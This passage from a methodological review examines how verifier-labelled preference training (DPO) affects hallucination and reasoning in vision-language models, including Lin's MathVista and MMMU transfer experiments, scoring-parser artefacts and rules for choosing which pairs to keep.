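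Shorter captions don't fully explain the fall in hallucination. The 7-billion-parameter model's captions became about 6% shorter, but the 13-billion-parameter model's became 20% longer while its CHAIR score fell from 48.3% to 28.0%.

One baseline in the study gives a rough idea of how much of this improvement is due to CLIP, the frozen part of the verifier, because it used no outside verifier. The learner wrote two answers, picked the better one itself and trained on that choice. This lowered the smaller model's CHAIR score to 24.0%, achieving 89% of the full method's improvement, compared with 56% for the larger model. However, the baseline also generated its candidates differently, so it doesn't isolate CLIP's effect. A separate test comes closer by changing only how candidates are scored. Its figures are averages over all the benchmarks.

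| Score used to form pairs | 7B learner | 13B learner |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 66.6 | 68.1 |
| The learner's probabilities only | 68.5 | 68.1 |
| CLIP only | 67.5 | 69.2 |
| Both | 72.4 | 72.0 |

Adding CLIP to the learner's own probabilities raised the average by nearly four points for both learners. This was two-thirds of the total gain for the smaller learner and almost all of it for the larger one.

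Yet CLIP alone gained only about one point. This is strange, because CLIP already had 90% of the weight in the main experiments. Raising its weight from 90% to 100% apparently lowers the smaller learner's result by nearly five points, although raising it from 50% to 90% had helped. The learner's probabilities may filter out awkward sentences that CLIP scores highly. The runs may also have differed in some other setting, and repeating them would help distinguish these explanations.

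The weight given to CLIP affected hallucination much more than question answering. When Zhou and colleagues raised it from 10% to 90%, the CHAIR hallucination score fell from 40.8% to 21.0%, but accuracy on ScienceQA rose only from 70.0% to 70.7%. The model had scored 66.8% on ScienceQA before this training, so most of the gain was already present at the 10% weight.

### Same answers, different labels

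A cleaner way to measure a verifier's contribution is to change only the labels and keep the candidate answers and training settings fixed. Liang and colleagues did this in November 2026 with five labelling rules, using candidates from VLFeedback rather than from the models being trained. The table gives the share of responses on Object HalBench that mention an object absent from the image.

| Labels from | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B | InternVL3-8B |
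|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 52.7% | 50.7% | 27.0% |
| GPT-4V ratings | 43.7% | 41.3% | 30.3% |
| CLIP | 42.3% | 45.7% | 26.7% |
| CLIP and a model's probabilities | 51.3% | 46.7% | 30.3% |
| Ordinary sparse autoencoder | 59.3% | 51.0% | 28.7% |
| Features shared by image and text | 18.7% | 26.7% | 21.0% |

For the smallest LLaVA model, training on the same answers with different labels had effects ranging from a clear deterioration to a reduction in errors of nearly two-thirds. Labels evidently matter a great deal, at least for this kind of error.

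The newest model trained, InternVL3-8B, improved the least. It was slightly worse after training on GPT-4V's labels, which had helped both LLaVA models. The difference is about ten responses out of 300, which could be chance, but the model also did worse on a second test of 500 images (34.4% before training and 38.0% after, where lower is better). Labels that help an older model may be of little use for training a better one.

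The results were similar when the learners wrote their own candidates, as they do in the loop. InternVL3-8B reached 29.3% with a language-model judge and 19.3% with the shared-feature score. In the first experiment, the smaller LLaVA model mentioned 48.0% of real objects with the shared-feature labels, down from 51.8%, so part of its improvement may have come from saying less. When it wrote its own candidates, it still mentioned 51.0% of the objects, and its hallucination rate fell to 23.0%.

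Yu and colleagues ran a comparable test on questions with definite answers. They sampled answers from Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B to questions about science diagrams (AI2D), charts (ChartQA) and multi-step problems (M3CoT). They then built one set of pairs with their checklists and another with "outcome-based filtering", which sorts answers by the final result. Training on the checklist pairs raised average accuracy from 81.1% to 82.7%. Surprisingly, the outcome-based pairs lowered it to 75.8%, with losses on all three benchmarks.

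If the outcome labels were accurate, chosen-response precision was close to 100% in that run, and the learner still got worse. A correct final answer can follow from faulty reasoning, particularly on multiple-choice questions, where a guess is often right. On the bicycle chart, a candidate that misread both bars by the same amount would still answer 30. DPO would reinforce the misreading along with the answer. But the checklist method also has rules about score margins and repeated answers, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

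### Random pairs and one-sided training

None of the six studies in the first table appears to have trained a learner on randomly labelled pairs. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of a gain comes from which answers were labelled as preferred and how much comes from running DPO itself.

*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) compares a vision-language model with 2 billion parameters before and after training on preference pairs. The model answered 500 prompts for each of four tasks. The researchers then trained one copy on 3,462 pairs labelled by a verifier, one on 2,000 pairs of the answers that a reward model scored highest and lowest, and one on 1,999 random pairs. Before training, 8.3% of the objects the model mentioned were absent from the image. The figure was 7.3% after training on the verified pairs, 7.9% after the reward model's pairs and 8.2% after the random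 ones. No run changed the question-answering result by more than 1.8 points.

The paper concludes that the labels added little over random pairs and that the loop "still lacks a demonstrated selector effect". That may be slightly too pessimistic, since random pairs achieved only a tenth of the gain from verified pairs. But the results differ by at most one object mention in a hundred, and the verified set was also 73% larger. The experiment can't rule out a useful effect of the labels, but it suggests that a single round with a small learner may produce very little improvement that could be attributed to a verifier.

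Another useful control is to train on the chosen answers alone. If that works as well, the rejected answers contribute nothing, and ordinary fine-tuning would be enough. Deng, Lu and colleagues tried this with pairs made by damaging the input. Training on the chosen answers alone was 2.5% worse than training on both, averaged over three benchmarks, so the rejected answers helped there even though no verifier had picked them.

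*Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation* (2026), a text-only study of clinical summaries, has one of the more careful designs. It compares DPO with training on the chosen answers alone, and with having the verifier pick the best of eight summaries written by the original model. If picking from eight works as well as the trained model, training has at most saved computation. The researchers chose between versions of the trained model on 48 development prompts, without using the test data. To stop the model from improving its score by saying less, they decided in advance to accept only versions whose summaries were at least 95% as long as the original model's and contained at most half a claim fewer on average.

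### Practising on the test

SuperIntelliAgent, the system of Lin and colleagues, has no separate training set. According to the paper, it "only needs a single pass over the evaluation dataset". Its pairs therefore came from the test prompts.

How serious this is depends on when the system scored the images. If it scored each image before training on that prompt, the test was fair, because the learner had practised only on earlier prompts. The paper does say that the system never generates a new image for a prompt after training on it. But the learner would then have faced the first few dozen prompts untrained, and an average gain of 11 points over all 553 prompts would be remarkable after only ten bursts of eight training steps, with two pairs per step. If the final learner instead generated new images for scoring, it was tested on prompts it had practised. A run on new prompts would show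 whether the learner also improves on prompts it has not practised.

The gains on GenEval were also uneven. Janus-1.3B went from 19 to 37 correct images on the 80 counting prompts and from 60 to 84 on the 99 prompts with two objects, which together account for two-thirds of its improvement. The larger Janus-Pro-7B rose from 76.3% to 83.5%. On the two other benchmarks, DPG-Bench and T2I-CompBench, gains were between 1.2 and 2.3 points. A third learner, Stable Diffusion v1.5, improved its overall GenEval score from 0.43 to 0.53. The text of the paper gives its original score as 0.06, but in the results table that is the score for one category.

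Yu and colleagues took their prompts from the training portions of AI2D, ChartQA and M3CoT and tested on the test portions. The test questions were new to the model but of the same kinds as the training questions, so this experiment doesn't show whether the improvement extends to other tasks. *LoV3D* split its data by patient so that the model couldn't recognise someone's brain from an earlier scan. Lin also held out some prompts and added runs with correct labels for comparison.

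### When the verifier and the test have something in common

A learner trained to score well with a verifier will also do well on any test that has the same weaknesses as the verifier. In *LoV3D*, for example, the main anatomical test measures agreement with the same FreeSurfer-based severity labels that the verifier uses. DPO raised this score from 81.6% to 82.6% and cut from 4.1% to 2.2% the rate at which the model called normal tissue severely abnormal. Some of this improvement may come from reading scans better, and some from imitating FreeSurfer more closely, including its mistakes.

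The diagnoses don't depend on FreeSurfer, but their accuracy rose only from 93.3% to 93.7%, or two more correct scans out of 479. The model also receives the patient's cognitive test scores, which make dementia much easier to diagnose. A classifier that used only the images reached 58.9%.

The largest improvement was in the wording of the summaries. BLEU-4, which measures how many short word sequences a text shares with a reference, rose from 0.354 to 0.584. But some of the chosen answers were the reference reports, and training on those would bring the model's wording closer to them even if its reading of scans stayed the same. A model given further ordinary training on the references would have been a natural comparison. The finished model also did well on scans from other sites, but those tests didn't include the model before DPO, so they don't measure what DPO contributed.

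Zhou and colleagues matched CLIP's image encoder to the learner's, so the two models share a component during training. Both have difficulty detecting details that this encoder fails to represent, so CLIP can't easily correct the learner on them. The CHAIR test uses annotated images and doesn't depend on CLIP.

Yu and colleagues seem to have used Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B as both learner and judge, so the outside knowledge came mostly from the checklists.

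If the judges used for training and testing reward the same style, test results can be as misleading as if the judges shared a component. After Liang and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on labels from language-model judges, its answers contained 2.3 times as many hedging phrases, and "seems to be" appeared 4.1 times as often. Such judges give hedged answers higher scores, so part of this change would count as progress on a test graded by a similar judge. Liang and colleagues left out MMHal-Bench, a popular benchmark, for that reason.

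Researchers can partly check for these problems by changing the judge. *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs* (2026) normally labels its pairs with Qwen2.5-VL-72B, and repeats this with Qwen3-VL-30B and with GPT-5 mini, which is from a different model family. Agreement between judges would be reassuring but not conclusive, because judges from different companies can share a bias toward hedged or confident prose.

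### The runs that nobody publishes

In quite a few published runs, training on preference pairs made the learner worse. Outcome-based filtering lowered Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B's score by more than five points, and the ordinary sparse autoencoder raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucination rate by nearly seven. Almost all of these runs, however, were baselines for the paper's proposed method. Researchers whose own method had failed would probably have changed the verifier or the learning rate and tried again, and readers would see only the version that worked. The number of positive studies is therefore weak evidence of how often the loop succeeds on a first attempt. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* is unusual in reporting almost no change from its own method.

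Selection can also happen within a paper. Deng, Zhao and colleagues sorted their pairs by the difference in CLIP score, divided them into ten groups and trained a separate model on each. They repeated this for three ways of choosing how much hallucination to add, producing 30 models in total. They tested the models on 150 difficult images, with GPT-4o grading the captions from 1 to 10, and reported the best one. It scored 7.76, compared with 6.58 for the model before this training.

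If ten models are equally good, the highest-scoring one will look better than it is by about 1.5 standard deviations of the noise in the scores. This bias is probably too small to explain a gain of 1.18, let alone the fall from 51.6% to 9.4% on Object HalBench. But it could easily explain why one way of adding hallucination seemed better than the others, since the three best scores were 7.67, 7.70 and 7.76. Using a separate set of images only to choose the model would have avoided this bias.

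The choice of baseline can also make a method look more effective than it is. In a larger experiment, Yu and colleagues drew on a pool of 300,000 instructions with checklists and report a gain of 8.65 points on their in-house benchmark. Their baseline was the original model instructed to answer concisely, which had lowered its score from 59.5 to 52.4. The trained model, also answering concisely, scored 61.0. This is a substantial improvement for anyone who needs short answers, but the score is only 1.5 points higher than the original model's score without that instruction.

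### Hallucination and reasoning

Studies that measured both kinds of ability mostly found larger gains in describing images accurately than in working out answers.

| Study | Describing or perceiving | Answering or reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, 7B learner | Captions with an absent object: 48.8% to 21.0% | ScienceQA: 66.8% to 70.7%; GQA: 62.0% to 62.3% |
| *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, verified pairs | Absent objects among those mentioned: 8.3% to 7.3% | No change beyond 1.8 points |
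| Yu and colleagues, larger experiment | Perception: 56.3 to 62.8 | Reasoning: 51.5 to 51.6 |
| Yu and colleagues, three benchmarks | Not measured separately | M3CoT: 77.0% to 79.1% |

The tasks may explain much of this. A caption contains many small claims, and a learner can correct a false one by leaving it out. DPO can do this by making a few words less likely, such as "bench" or "traffic light" in street scenes where the learner tends to add them. But a question about a chart needs an answer, so a learner that stops giving a wrong one, such as 25, has to give another, which may also be wrong.

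Usable pairs are also easier to find for captions. Two long descriptions of the same photograph usually differ in how many errors they contain, whereas all four answers to a hard question are often wrong.

Deng, Lu and colleagues reported broader gains for the newer LLaVA-v1.6, with an average of 4.0% over seven benchmarks and 6.4% on ScienceQA. But their method has a second stage, in which the learner trains on existing instruction data that comes with answers. The trained model also describes the image before it answers a question, which accounts for 1.1 points of the average and 2.8 points on ScienceQA. The preference pairs involved only image descriptions, so it is hard to say how much they contributed to reasoning.

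The 2.1-point gain on M3CoT is better evidence that preference pairs can improve reasoning in a current model. But the gain depended on checklists from stronger models, and the same model's M3CoT score fell 3.6 points when the pairs came from outcome-based filtering.

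## Experiments that move one verifier between tasks

Most of the training studies described so far pair a verifier with one kind of task, so they can't show whether a verifier that worked on charts will also work on college exams. Lin tested this in two experiments, which appeared in June and September 2026 as successive versions of one paper. In both, the verifier stays the same while the questions change from MathVista to MMMU.

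| | June 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Learners | Qwen3-VL-2B, then a second learner | Qwen3-VL-4B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen3-VL-8B |
| Verifiers | Four open Qwen models | Gemini-3.1-Pro, Gemini-2.5-Pro |
| MathVista | Gains of 5.5 to 9.2 points | +9.6 on self-training prompts, +8.0 held out |
| MMMU | Losses of 3.4 to 10.9 points | +3.52 on self-training prompts, −1.42 held out |
| MMMU score before training | 17.9% | 51.4% (4B learner, held out) |

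The June figures are for Qwen3-VL-2B. The September MathVista figures come from a single learner and verifier, and the MMMU changes are averages over all six combinations.

The September version appears to be the latest, and no other group seems to have repeated either experiment. *When to Rethink* (2026) has the nearest related result. How well vision-language models checked their own answers depended on the model and the prompt, and no single prompt was consistently best across tasks. That fits Lin's general point about verifiers but doesn't replicate the training results.

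### June: the same verifiers help and harm

In June, Lin trained Qwen3-VL-2B with each of the four verifiers, using two random seeds per verifier. All four improved the learner's MathVista score but lowered its MMMU score from 17.9% to between 7.0% and 14.5%, even though the training loss fell.

The verifiers had higher rubric accuracy on MathVista, which may explain this result. But the least accurate verifier scored 0.35, below the 0.5 expected from a coin toss, and its learner still gained at least 5.5 points. Either its verdicts poorly reflected how well it ranked answers, or some of the gain had little to do with the labels. Training on randomly labelled pairs would help distinguish these explanations.

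### A starting score below guessing

A more basic problem with the MMMU result is that Lin's learner scored 17.9% before any training, below the 22.1% that Yue and colleagues reported for picking options at random on the validation set. About 94% of MMMU's questions are multiple choice.

The model was probably not that weak. The older Qwen2.5-VL-3B scores 53.1% on MMMU, according to the *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), and Qwen3-VL-2B seems to be at least as capable despite being smaller. On MMStar, another set of visual questions, Qwen3-VL-2B scores 68.1% in the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), while the older model scores 55.9%. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the 68.1% is for a version that reasons at length before answering, but it still makes an MMMU score below chance very surprising.

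A likelier explanation is that the scoring program couldn't parse many of the answers. Suppose the bicycle question had four options and the correct one, 30, was option C. A program that looks for a letter might mark "March was higher by 30 bicycles" as wrong.

An effect of this kind can be large. In *Learning to Look*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct on 425 MMMU questions. It scored 8.9% when the evaluation program didn't parse its answers, and 55.1% when they re-scored the same outputs. *VISTA-Bench* (2026) describes a similar weakness in VLMEvalKit, the evaluation software Zhao and colleagues used. Exact string matching can be unreliable when an answer is long or includes an explanation, so the VISTA-Bench team had a GPT model extract the final answer first.

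The official MMMU scorer wouldn't normally produce a result as low as Lin's. When it finds no valid answer to a multiple-choice question, it picks an option at random, so a model that gave no valid answers would still score close to 22%. Lin therefore probably used stricter scoring in June.

If so, the June losses may not mean that the learner forgot how to answer college questions. Suppose its true accuracy was 50% throughout. If the scoring program could read 36% of the answers, whether right or wrong, it would report a score of about 18%. If training made the answers wordier and the readable share fell to 14%, the score would drop to 7%, the worst result Lin observed, even though what the learner knew had not changed.

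Training could well have had that effect, because a verifier with a rubric can give more credit to an answer that sets out its steps than to a bare letter, so DPO would favour longer answers. This is speculative, since it depends on how the learner's answers changed, but re-scoring the saved outputs with a better parser would test it with little compute.

An unreadable answer is still a failure if another program has to use it. But a clearer instruction or a better parser might fix that problem, while neither would restore a lost ability. So the losses reported in the June experiment, though large, are weak evidence that a verifier can damage a learner's reasoning.

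Unreadable answers would also help explain the verifiers' very low measured accuracy on MMMU, since Lin checked their verdicts against the same scorer.

### More accurate verifiers, more damage?

For Qwen3-VL-2B, the verifiers with higher accuracy on MMMU did more damage. This may be because the effects of a more consistent verifier's labels add up. If such a verifier rewards something harmful, such as long answers that the scorer can't parse, the learner would move further in that direction.

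The evidence for such a rule is weak, however, because it comes from only four verifiers with two seeds each. Four results can fall into 24 orders, two of which would have looked interesting, so one of those two would appear by chance one time in 12. The pattern also didn't recur cleanly with the second learner.

The September results weakly show the same pattern. With Qwen3-VL-4B as the learner, Gemini-3.1-Pro chose a correct answer for 41% of the MMMU pairs and Gemini-2.5-Pro for 31%. Yet the learner trained with Gemini-3.1-Pro scored 50.5% on held-out questions, compared with 51.5% for the one trained with Gemini-2.5-Pro, averaged over three runs. That difference amounts to two questions in 200 and could easily be due to chance.

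### The proposed safety threshold

The June version also advises developers to use a verifier on a task only if it is at least as accurate as the learner on that task. This sounds sensible, since we wouldn't normally ask a weaker student to mark a stronger student's work.

Lin's own results don't support the rule. It would have admitted the two most harmful verifiers on MMMU and excluded one that helped on MathVista. The rule is correct for five of the eight combinations of verifier and benchmark, only one more than if it admitted every verifier.

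The rule also compares two different quantities, the share of questions the learner answers correctly and the share of answers the verifier judges correctly. A verifier that approves every answer has the same accuracy as the learner, so it always passes, although its verdicts contain no information about which answer is better. A verifier that guessed at random would also pass if the learner scored as low as June's did on MMMU.

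A more sensible check would compare the verifier's selection efficiency with that of a random pick. This requires labelled questions, but so does Lin's rule. It would still test only the quality of the labels, and the September experiment suggests that good labels may not be enough.

### September: better on old questions, no better on new ones

The September experiment improved on the first by using larger learners and much stronger verifiers. Lin also held out some questions, and the starting scores were no longer below chance.

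The MathVista test used Qwen3-VL-4B as the learner and Gemini-3.1-Pro as the verifier. Accuracy rose from 65.4% to 75.0% on the 500 self-training prompts and from 65.0% to 73.0% on 300 held-out questions, so about five-sixths of the gain carried over to questions the learner had not trained on.

With the same learner and verifier on MMMU, accuracy on the self-training prompts rose from 49.5% to an average of 53.3% over three runs. On the 200 held-out questions, it fell from 51.4% to 50.5%. Across all six combinations of learner and verifier, accuracy rose by an average of 3.52 points on self-training prompts and fell by an average of 1.42 points on held-out ones.

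Lin calls this "silent negative transfer". A verifier that helped on one task is used on another, where the usual signs of success still appear but the learner gets worse on questions outside the training set. The reassuring sign was a falling loss in June and rising accuracy on the self-training prompts in September. Rising accuracy is more persuasive because it measures whether the answers are right.

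With Qwen3-VL-4B and Gemini-3.1-Pro, MMMU pairs with a correct chosen answer outnumbered preference reversals by more than three to one. This imbalance can explain the gain on self-training prompts, because it can raise accuracy on the same questions even if the learner only becomes more likely to give particular answers.

The held-out results for MMMU are uneven.

| Learner | Verifier | Change in held-out accuracy, in points |
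|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Gemini-3.1-Pro | −1.7, −0.8 and −0.2 in three runs |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Gemini-2.5-Pro | −0.5, +0.7 and +0.1 in three runs |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B | Each with both verifiers | −8.4 in total over four combinations, one run each |

The average of −1.42 counts one run per combination, using the middle figure in each of the first two rows. Counted this way, the smallest learner barely changed, and nearly all of the average loss comes from the two larger learners, for which Lin reports only one run each. One combination accounts for more than half of the total loss, and the average loss over the other five is less than 0.9 points.

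### What 200 questions can detect

A score near 50% on 200 questions has a standard error of about 3.5 points. In other words, if Lin had drawn a different 200 questions of the same kind, the score would typically have differed from the learner's true accuracy by about that much. (Scores such as 49.7% aren't a whole number of questions out of 200, so Lin may have averaged several answers per question, which would reduce the error somewhat.)

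Testing the same learner on the same questions before and after training is more precise, because only the questions whose result changes add noise. If training changed 30 of the 200 results, some from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, the standard error of the change would be about 2.7 points, about twice the average loss of 1.42 points.

The six combinations are not independent, so averaging over them reduces the standard error less than it otherwise would. All six use the same held-out questions, and if these happen to include many on which training does harm, all six results will be lower. The combinations also share learners and verifiers, and all the learners belong to the Qwen family. Even if the combinations were independent, the standard error of the average would be 1.1 points, and the loss would be only 1.3 standard errors from zero.

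A sign test has the same problem. It ignores the size of each change and measures how likely it is that so many would go in the same direction by chance. Filtering the pairs by the verifier's confidence gave better held-out accuracy than unfiltered training in all six combinations, for which a sign test gives p = 0.031. This overstates the evidence because the test treats the combinations as six independent experiments. The result also concerns the benefit of filtering, not whether unfiltered training does harm. At most five of the six changes under unfiltered training were losses, so a sign test for harm gives p = 0.22 at best.

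Repeating the runs with other seeds doesn't solve the problem either. The three scores for Qwen3-VL-4B with Gemini-3.1-Pro are within 1.5 points of one another, which shows that randomness in training has little effect. But Lin rightly warns that this spread isn't a confidence interval, because every run was scored on the same 200 questions.

Ordinary fine-tuning can also raise or lower an MMMU score by about a point. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B in five ways on general instruction data, without a verifier or preference training. Four of the five added an exercise in locating parts of an image. The model started at 55.1% and finished between 54.1% and 56.5%.

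Detecting a true loss of 1.42 points at two standard errors would take about 3,000 held-out questions if 15% of results changed. MMMU has about 11,500 questions in total, enough for a much better test.

Another kind of evidence suggests that the harm was real in at least one case. For Qwen3-VL-8B with Gemini-2.5-Pro, the cosine between the update and the direction that would improve held-out performance was −0.13 at the start of training and fell steadily to −0.22 by the end. This learner lost held-out accuracy. But Lin reports such a trajectory for only one combination, so it can't establish that verifiers generally do harm on MMMU.

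The evidence for the MathVista gain is stronger. After training, the learner answered 24 more of the 300 held-out questions correctly. That gain would be at least two standard errors above zero unless training had changed the result on more than 144 questions, nearly half of them. The difference between tasks is also fairly well supported. With the same verifier, the same learner gained 8.0 points on MathVista and changed by an average of −0.9 points on MMMU. If 20% of the MathVista results and 15% of the MMMU results changed, that difference of 8.9 points would be about 2.4 standard errors.

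The September experiment gives reasonable evidence that success on MathVista doesn't predict success on MMMU. It gives much weaker evidence that the loop made the learners worse on MMMU rather than leaving them about the same. For a developer, either result would mean that the training had failed, but only a drop in performance would make it dangerous to deploy the trained model without further checks.

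### Correct labels barely helped

Lin also trained the learners on MMMU pairs ordered by the answer key, to test whether the failure would have occurred even with perfect labels. These pairs improved held-out accuracy by an average of only 0.80 points over the six combinations.

If we take the averages at face value, the verifiers' mistakes lowered the MMMU result by 2.2 points, turning a gain of 0.80 with correct labels into a loss of 1.42. That difference is small beside the 8.0 points that training gained on MathVista with an imperfect verifier. Even a flawless verifier would have left the gain on MMMU more than seven points lower. Lin similarly describes MMMU as mainly limited by transfer, with some additional harm from the verifier.

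The runs with Qwen3-VL-4B and Gemini-3.1-Pro show the problem most clearly.

| Training pairs | Self-training prompts | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained learner) | 49.5% | 51.4% |
| Ordered by the verifier | 53.3% | 50.5% |
| Ordered by the answer key | 61.0% | 51.2% |

With correct labels, the learner gained 11.5 points on the questions it practised, but its held-out accuracy changed by −0.2 points. If MMMU gains had carried over as well as those on MathVista, held-out accuracy would have risen by more than nine points, which is more than three standard errors above the observed change, assuming 15% of results changed. This gap is much stronger evidence than the small average loss, and it doesn't depend on whether the verifier did any harm. It also shows that accuracy on self-training prompts can be a poor guide to accuracy elsewhere, because the run with the largest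 gain on those prompts produced no detectable improvement on other questions.

How often the verifier chose a correct answer doesn't fully explain the contrast between benchmarks either. Among the pairs for which Gemini-3.1-Pro returned a usable confidence score, the chosen answer was correct 52% of the time on both MathVista and MMMU. The 41% figure for MMMU covers a wider set of pairs. The verifier-induced update was still much closer to the correct direction on MathVista, so the labels were more useful there. A developer who checked only this 52% accuracy would have expected similar results on the two benchmarks.

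The two benchmarks also differ in how much a model can learn from a small sample. Lin's MathVista experiment had 500 self-training prompts, most of which call for related skills such as reading a value from a chart or working with a diagram. MMMU covers 30 subjects, and the pool for Qwen3-VL-4B and Gemini-3.1-Pro contained 230 pairs, or about eight per subject if they were spread evenly. Eight pairs about music theory are unlikely to teach a model much about that subject, and would help even less with an unrelated one such as chemistry.

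Lin's comparison changes the amount and variety of the training data along with the task. Training on 230 MathVista pairs, or on several thousand from a single MMMU subject, would help separate their effects. A MathVista run with correct labels would also be useful, because without one we can't tell how much the verifier's errors hurt performance on the task where it succeeded.

Poor transfer on MMMU may be avoidable. When Lin kept only the questions that passed a filter on the verifier's confidence and used the answer key to order those pairs, Qwen3-VL-4B's held-out accuracy rose to 54.8%, from 51.2% with correct labels for all the pairs. The choice of training questions therefore affected accuracy even when every label was right.

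## Experiments on which pairs to keep

A developer without an answer key has to choose training pairs by the verifier's scores, and Lin's two papers recommend different rules. In June, Lin kept the pairs with the largest score margins. In September, Lin instead kept the pairs whose chosen answers scored highest, and found that filtering by margin produced slightly worse pairs than not filtering.

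### The case for large margins

A minimum margin screens out pairs whose order may be only noise in the scores. Lin's June paper adds a theorem about how much the updates vary. It compares two ways of filling the buffer of pairs from which training draws. In both, the verifier marks each candidate as good or bad. Uniform replay stores every combination of a good and a bad candidate, up to four pairs per prompt when there are four candidates. Progress-gated replay stores only the pair with the largest margin. Let g_U and g_G be the updates from single pairs drawn from the two buffers. The theorem assumes that

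E[g_G] = E[g_U] and Var(g_G) = ρ Var(g_U), with 0 < ρ ≤ 1.

It concludes that, once the buffers are full, a training step under progress-gated replay has ρ times the variance of a step under uniform replay. This holds because each step averages the updates from B pairs, which divides the variance under both methods by B and leaves their ratio unchanged. With lower variance, the learner wastes less training on updates that later cancel out.

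The conclusion nearly restates the second assumption. The first assumption matters more, since it requires the selected pairs to point, on average, in the same direction as all the pairs together. If the verifier is wrong more often in its most confident comparisons than in the rest, keeping only those comparisons makes the update steadier but its direction worse. Lin offered this as the explanation for the June losses on MMMU.

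Lin checked the theorem only on a toy simulation that involved no language model. The simulation took ρ as an input, and the measured ratio matched it to within 0.02. This match confirms the algebra, but not that ρ is below 1 for real pairs or that the two sets of pairs agree in direction. Lin tried to measure ρ on a real vision-language model but had no result to report.

Experiments in image generation give some support for keeping pairs with large margins. *Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization* (2025) scored four images and trained on all six possible pairs, on those with the largest margin, or on those with the smallest. Learning was fastest and the final result best with the largest-margin pairs, and learning was slowest with the smallest-margin pairs. *Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (2025) proves that DPO converges faster on pairs whose rewards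 and probabilities under the learner both differ widely and in the same direction. But the theorem takes the reward as given, and the images differ in quality by degree rather than being right or wrong, so neither result covers a verifier that gives a high score to a wrong answer.

### Large margins and mediocre answers

In September, Lin compared the two rules at equal coverage, meaning both kept the same share of pairs. The table gives chosen-response precision on MMMU for two combinations of learner and verifier, counting only pairs for which the verifier returned a usable confidence score.

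| Pairs kept | Qwen3-VL-4B, highest chosen scores | Qwen3-VL-4B, largest margins | Qwen3-VL-8B, highest chosen scores | Qwen3-VL-8B, largest margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 80% | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| 60% | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| 40% | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.78 | 0.40 |

The fall from 0.52 to 0.47 could be chance. This combination produced only 230 pairs, so 40% of those with usable scores is probably about 70, and a precision near 0.5 then has a standard error of about 6 points. The gap between 0.47 and 0.87 is far too large to be chance. MathVista, where unfiltered training had worked, showed the same pattern. Precision there was 0.52 for all pairs, 0.45 for the 30% with the largest margins, and 0.87 for the 30% with the highest chosen scores.

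The margin between two scores can be large because the chosen answer is very good or because the rejected one is very bad. Suppose all four answers about a difficult chart are wrong. The best scores 0.5 because it gets partial credit for subtracting, and the worst scores 0 because it breaks off mid-sentence. On an easier chart, a correct answer scores 0.95 and a nearly correct one 0.65. The first pair has a margin of 0.5 and the second only 0.3, so filtering for large margins would keep the first pair before the second, even though it contains no correct answer. Hard questions may well produce more of these pairs, since they lead the learner to write more garbled answers and fewer correct ones.

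A much larger text-only experiment shows the same mechanism. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026), raising the minimum margin from one rating point to five lowered the average rating of the rejected answers from 3.70 to 0.92, while the average for the chosen answers stayed between 5.8 and 6.0. The stricter filter therefore kept pairs with worse rejected answers but not better chosen ones. It also reduced the number of pairs from 148,764 to 1,815.

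Margin can also be of little use for filtering when nearly every pair has a large one. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes 245,898 pairs of answers drawn from models of very unequal ability and scored from 1 to 5. About 97% of the rejected answers scored at or near the bottom of the scale, and 87% of the chosen ones scored at least 4.9. Scores for candidates from a single learner should be less extreme.

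### Gating on the chosen answer

Lin calls the September rule asymmetric acceptance gating. It keeps a pair only if the score of the chosen answer reaches a threshold τ:

s(y⁺) ≥ τ.

The rule is asymmetric because it sets no condition on the rejected answer. It is justified by a theorem about fixed coverage, which an exchange argument can explain. Suppose that answers with higher scores are at least as likely to be correct as those with lower scores, and that a developer wants to keep 100 pairs. If a kept pair's chosen answer scores 0.6 and a discarded pair's scores 0.8, swapping the pairs can't lower the expected number of correct chosen answers. Repeating such swaps leads to the 100 pairs with the highest-scored chosen answers, so no other selection of 100 has higher expected precision.

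The condition requires the scores to rank correctness across prompts as well as within them. A verifier might order the candidates correctly for every chart and every anatomy diagram but score all anatomy answers 0.2 too high. Gating would then admit too many wrong anatomy answers, whereas the extra 0.2 would cancel out in the margin. The rule also assumes that the rejected answer's score adds no information about whether the chosen answer is correct.

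*Does the Question Really Matter?* (2026), a study of data selection for ordinary fine-tuning of vision-language models, found that an evaluator's confidence fell in quite different ranges depending on the task, the answer format and the style of the prompt. A single confidence threshold could therefore discard hard but valid examples and keep easy ones that a model can guess from the text. A developer could instead keep the top 60% of pairs within each subject, although that would also keep pairs from subjects the verifier can't judge.

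Asking the verifier several times is another way to measure confidence. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026), a language model judged each of its own answers n times, and the share of "correct" verdicts served as the score. On logic puzzles, the verdicts became more accurate as the share required to accept an answer rose, although a wrong answer that the verifier judges correct every time would still be accepted.

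For Qwen3-VL-4B and Gemini-3.1-Pro, a threshold of 0.5 changed the mix of MMMU pairs as follows.

| | All 230 pairs | Chosen score at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer correct | 40.9% | 60.6% |
| Preference reversal | 12.0% | 4.5% |
| Both answers wrong | 47.1% | 34.9% |

The last row is the remainder after the first two. Gating cut the reversal rate by more than 60% but the share of pairs with two wrong answers by only about a quarter. More than a third of the pairs that passed the gate still preferred one wrong answer to another, because the verifier had scored the preferred answer at least 0.5.

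A stricter threshold gives cleaner labels but fewer of them. Lin measured the trade-off by accuracy on the self-training prompts.

| Pairs kept | Chosen-response precision | Gain on self-training prompts, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.63 | 8.9 |
| 60% | 0.81 | 10.8 |
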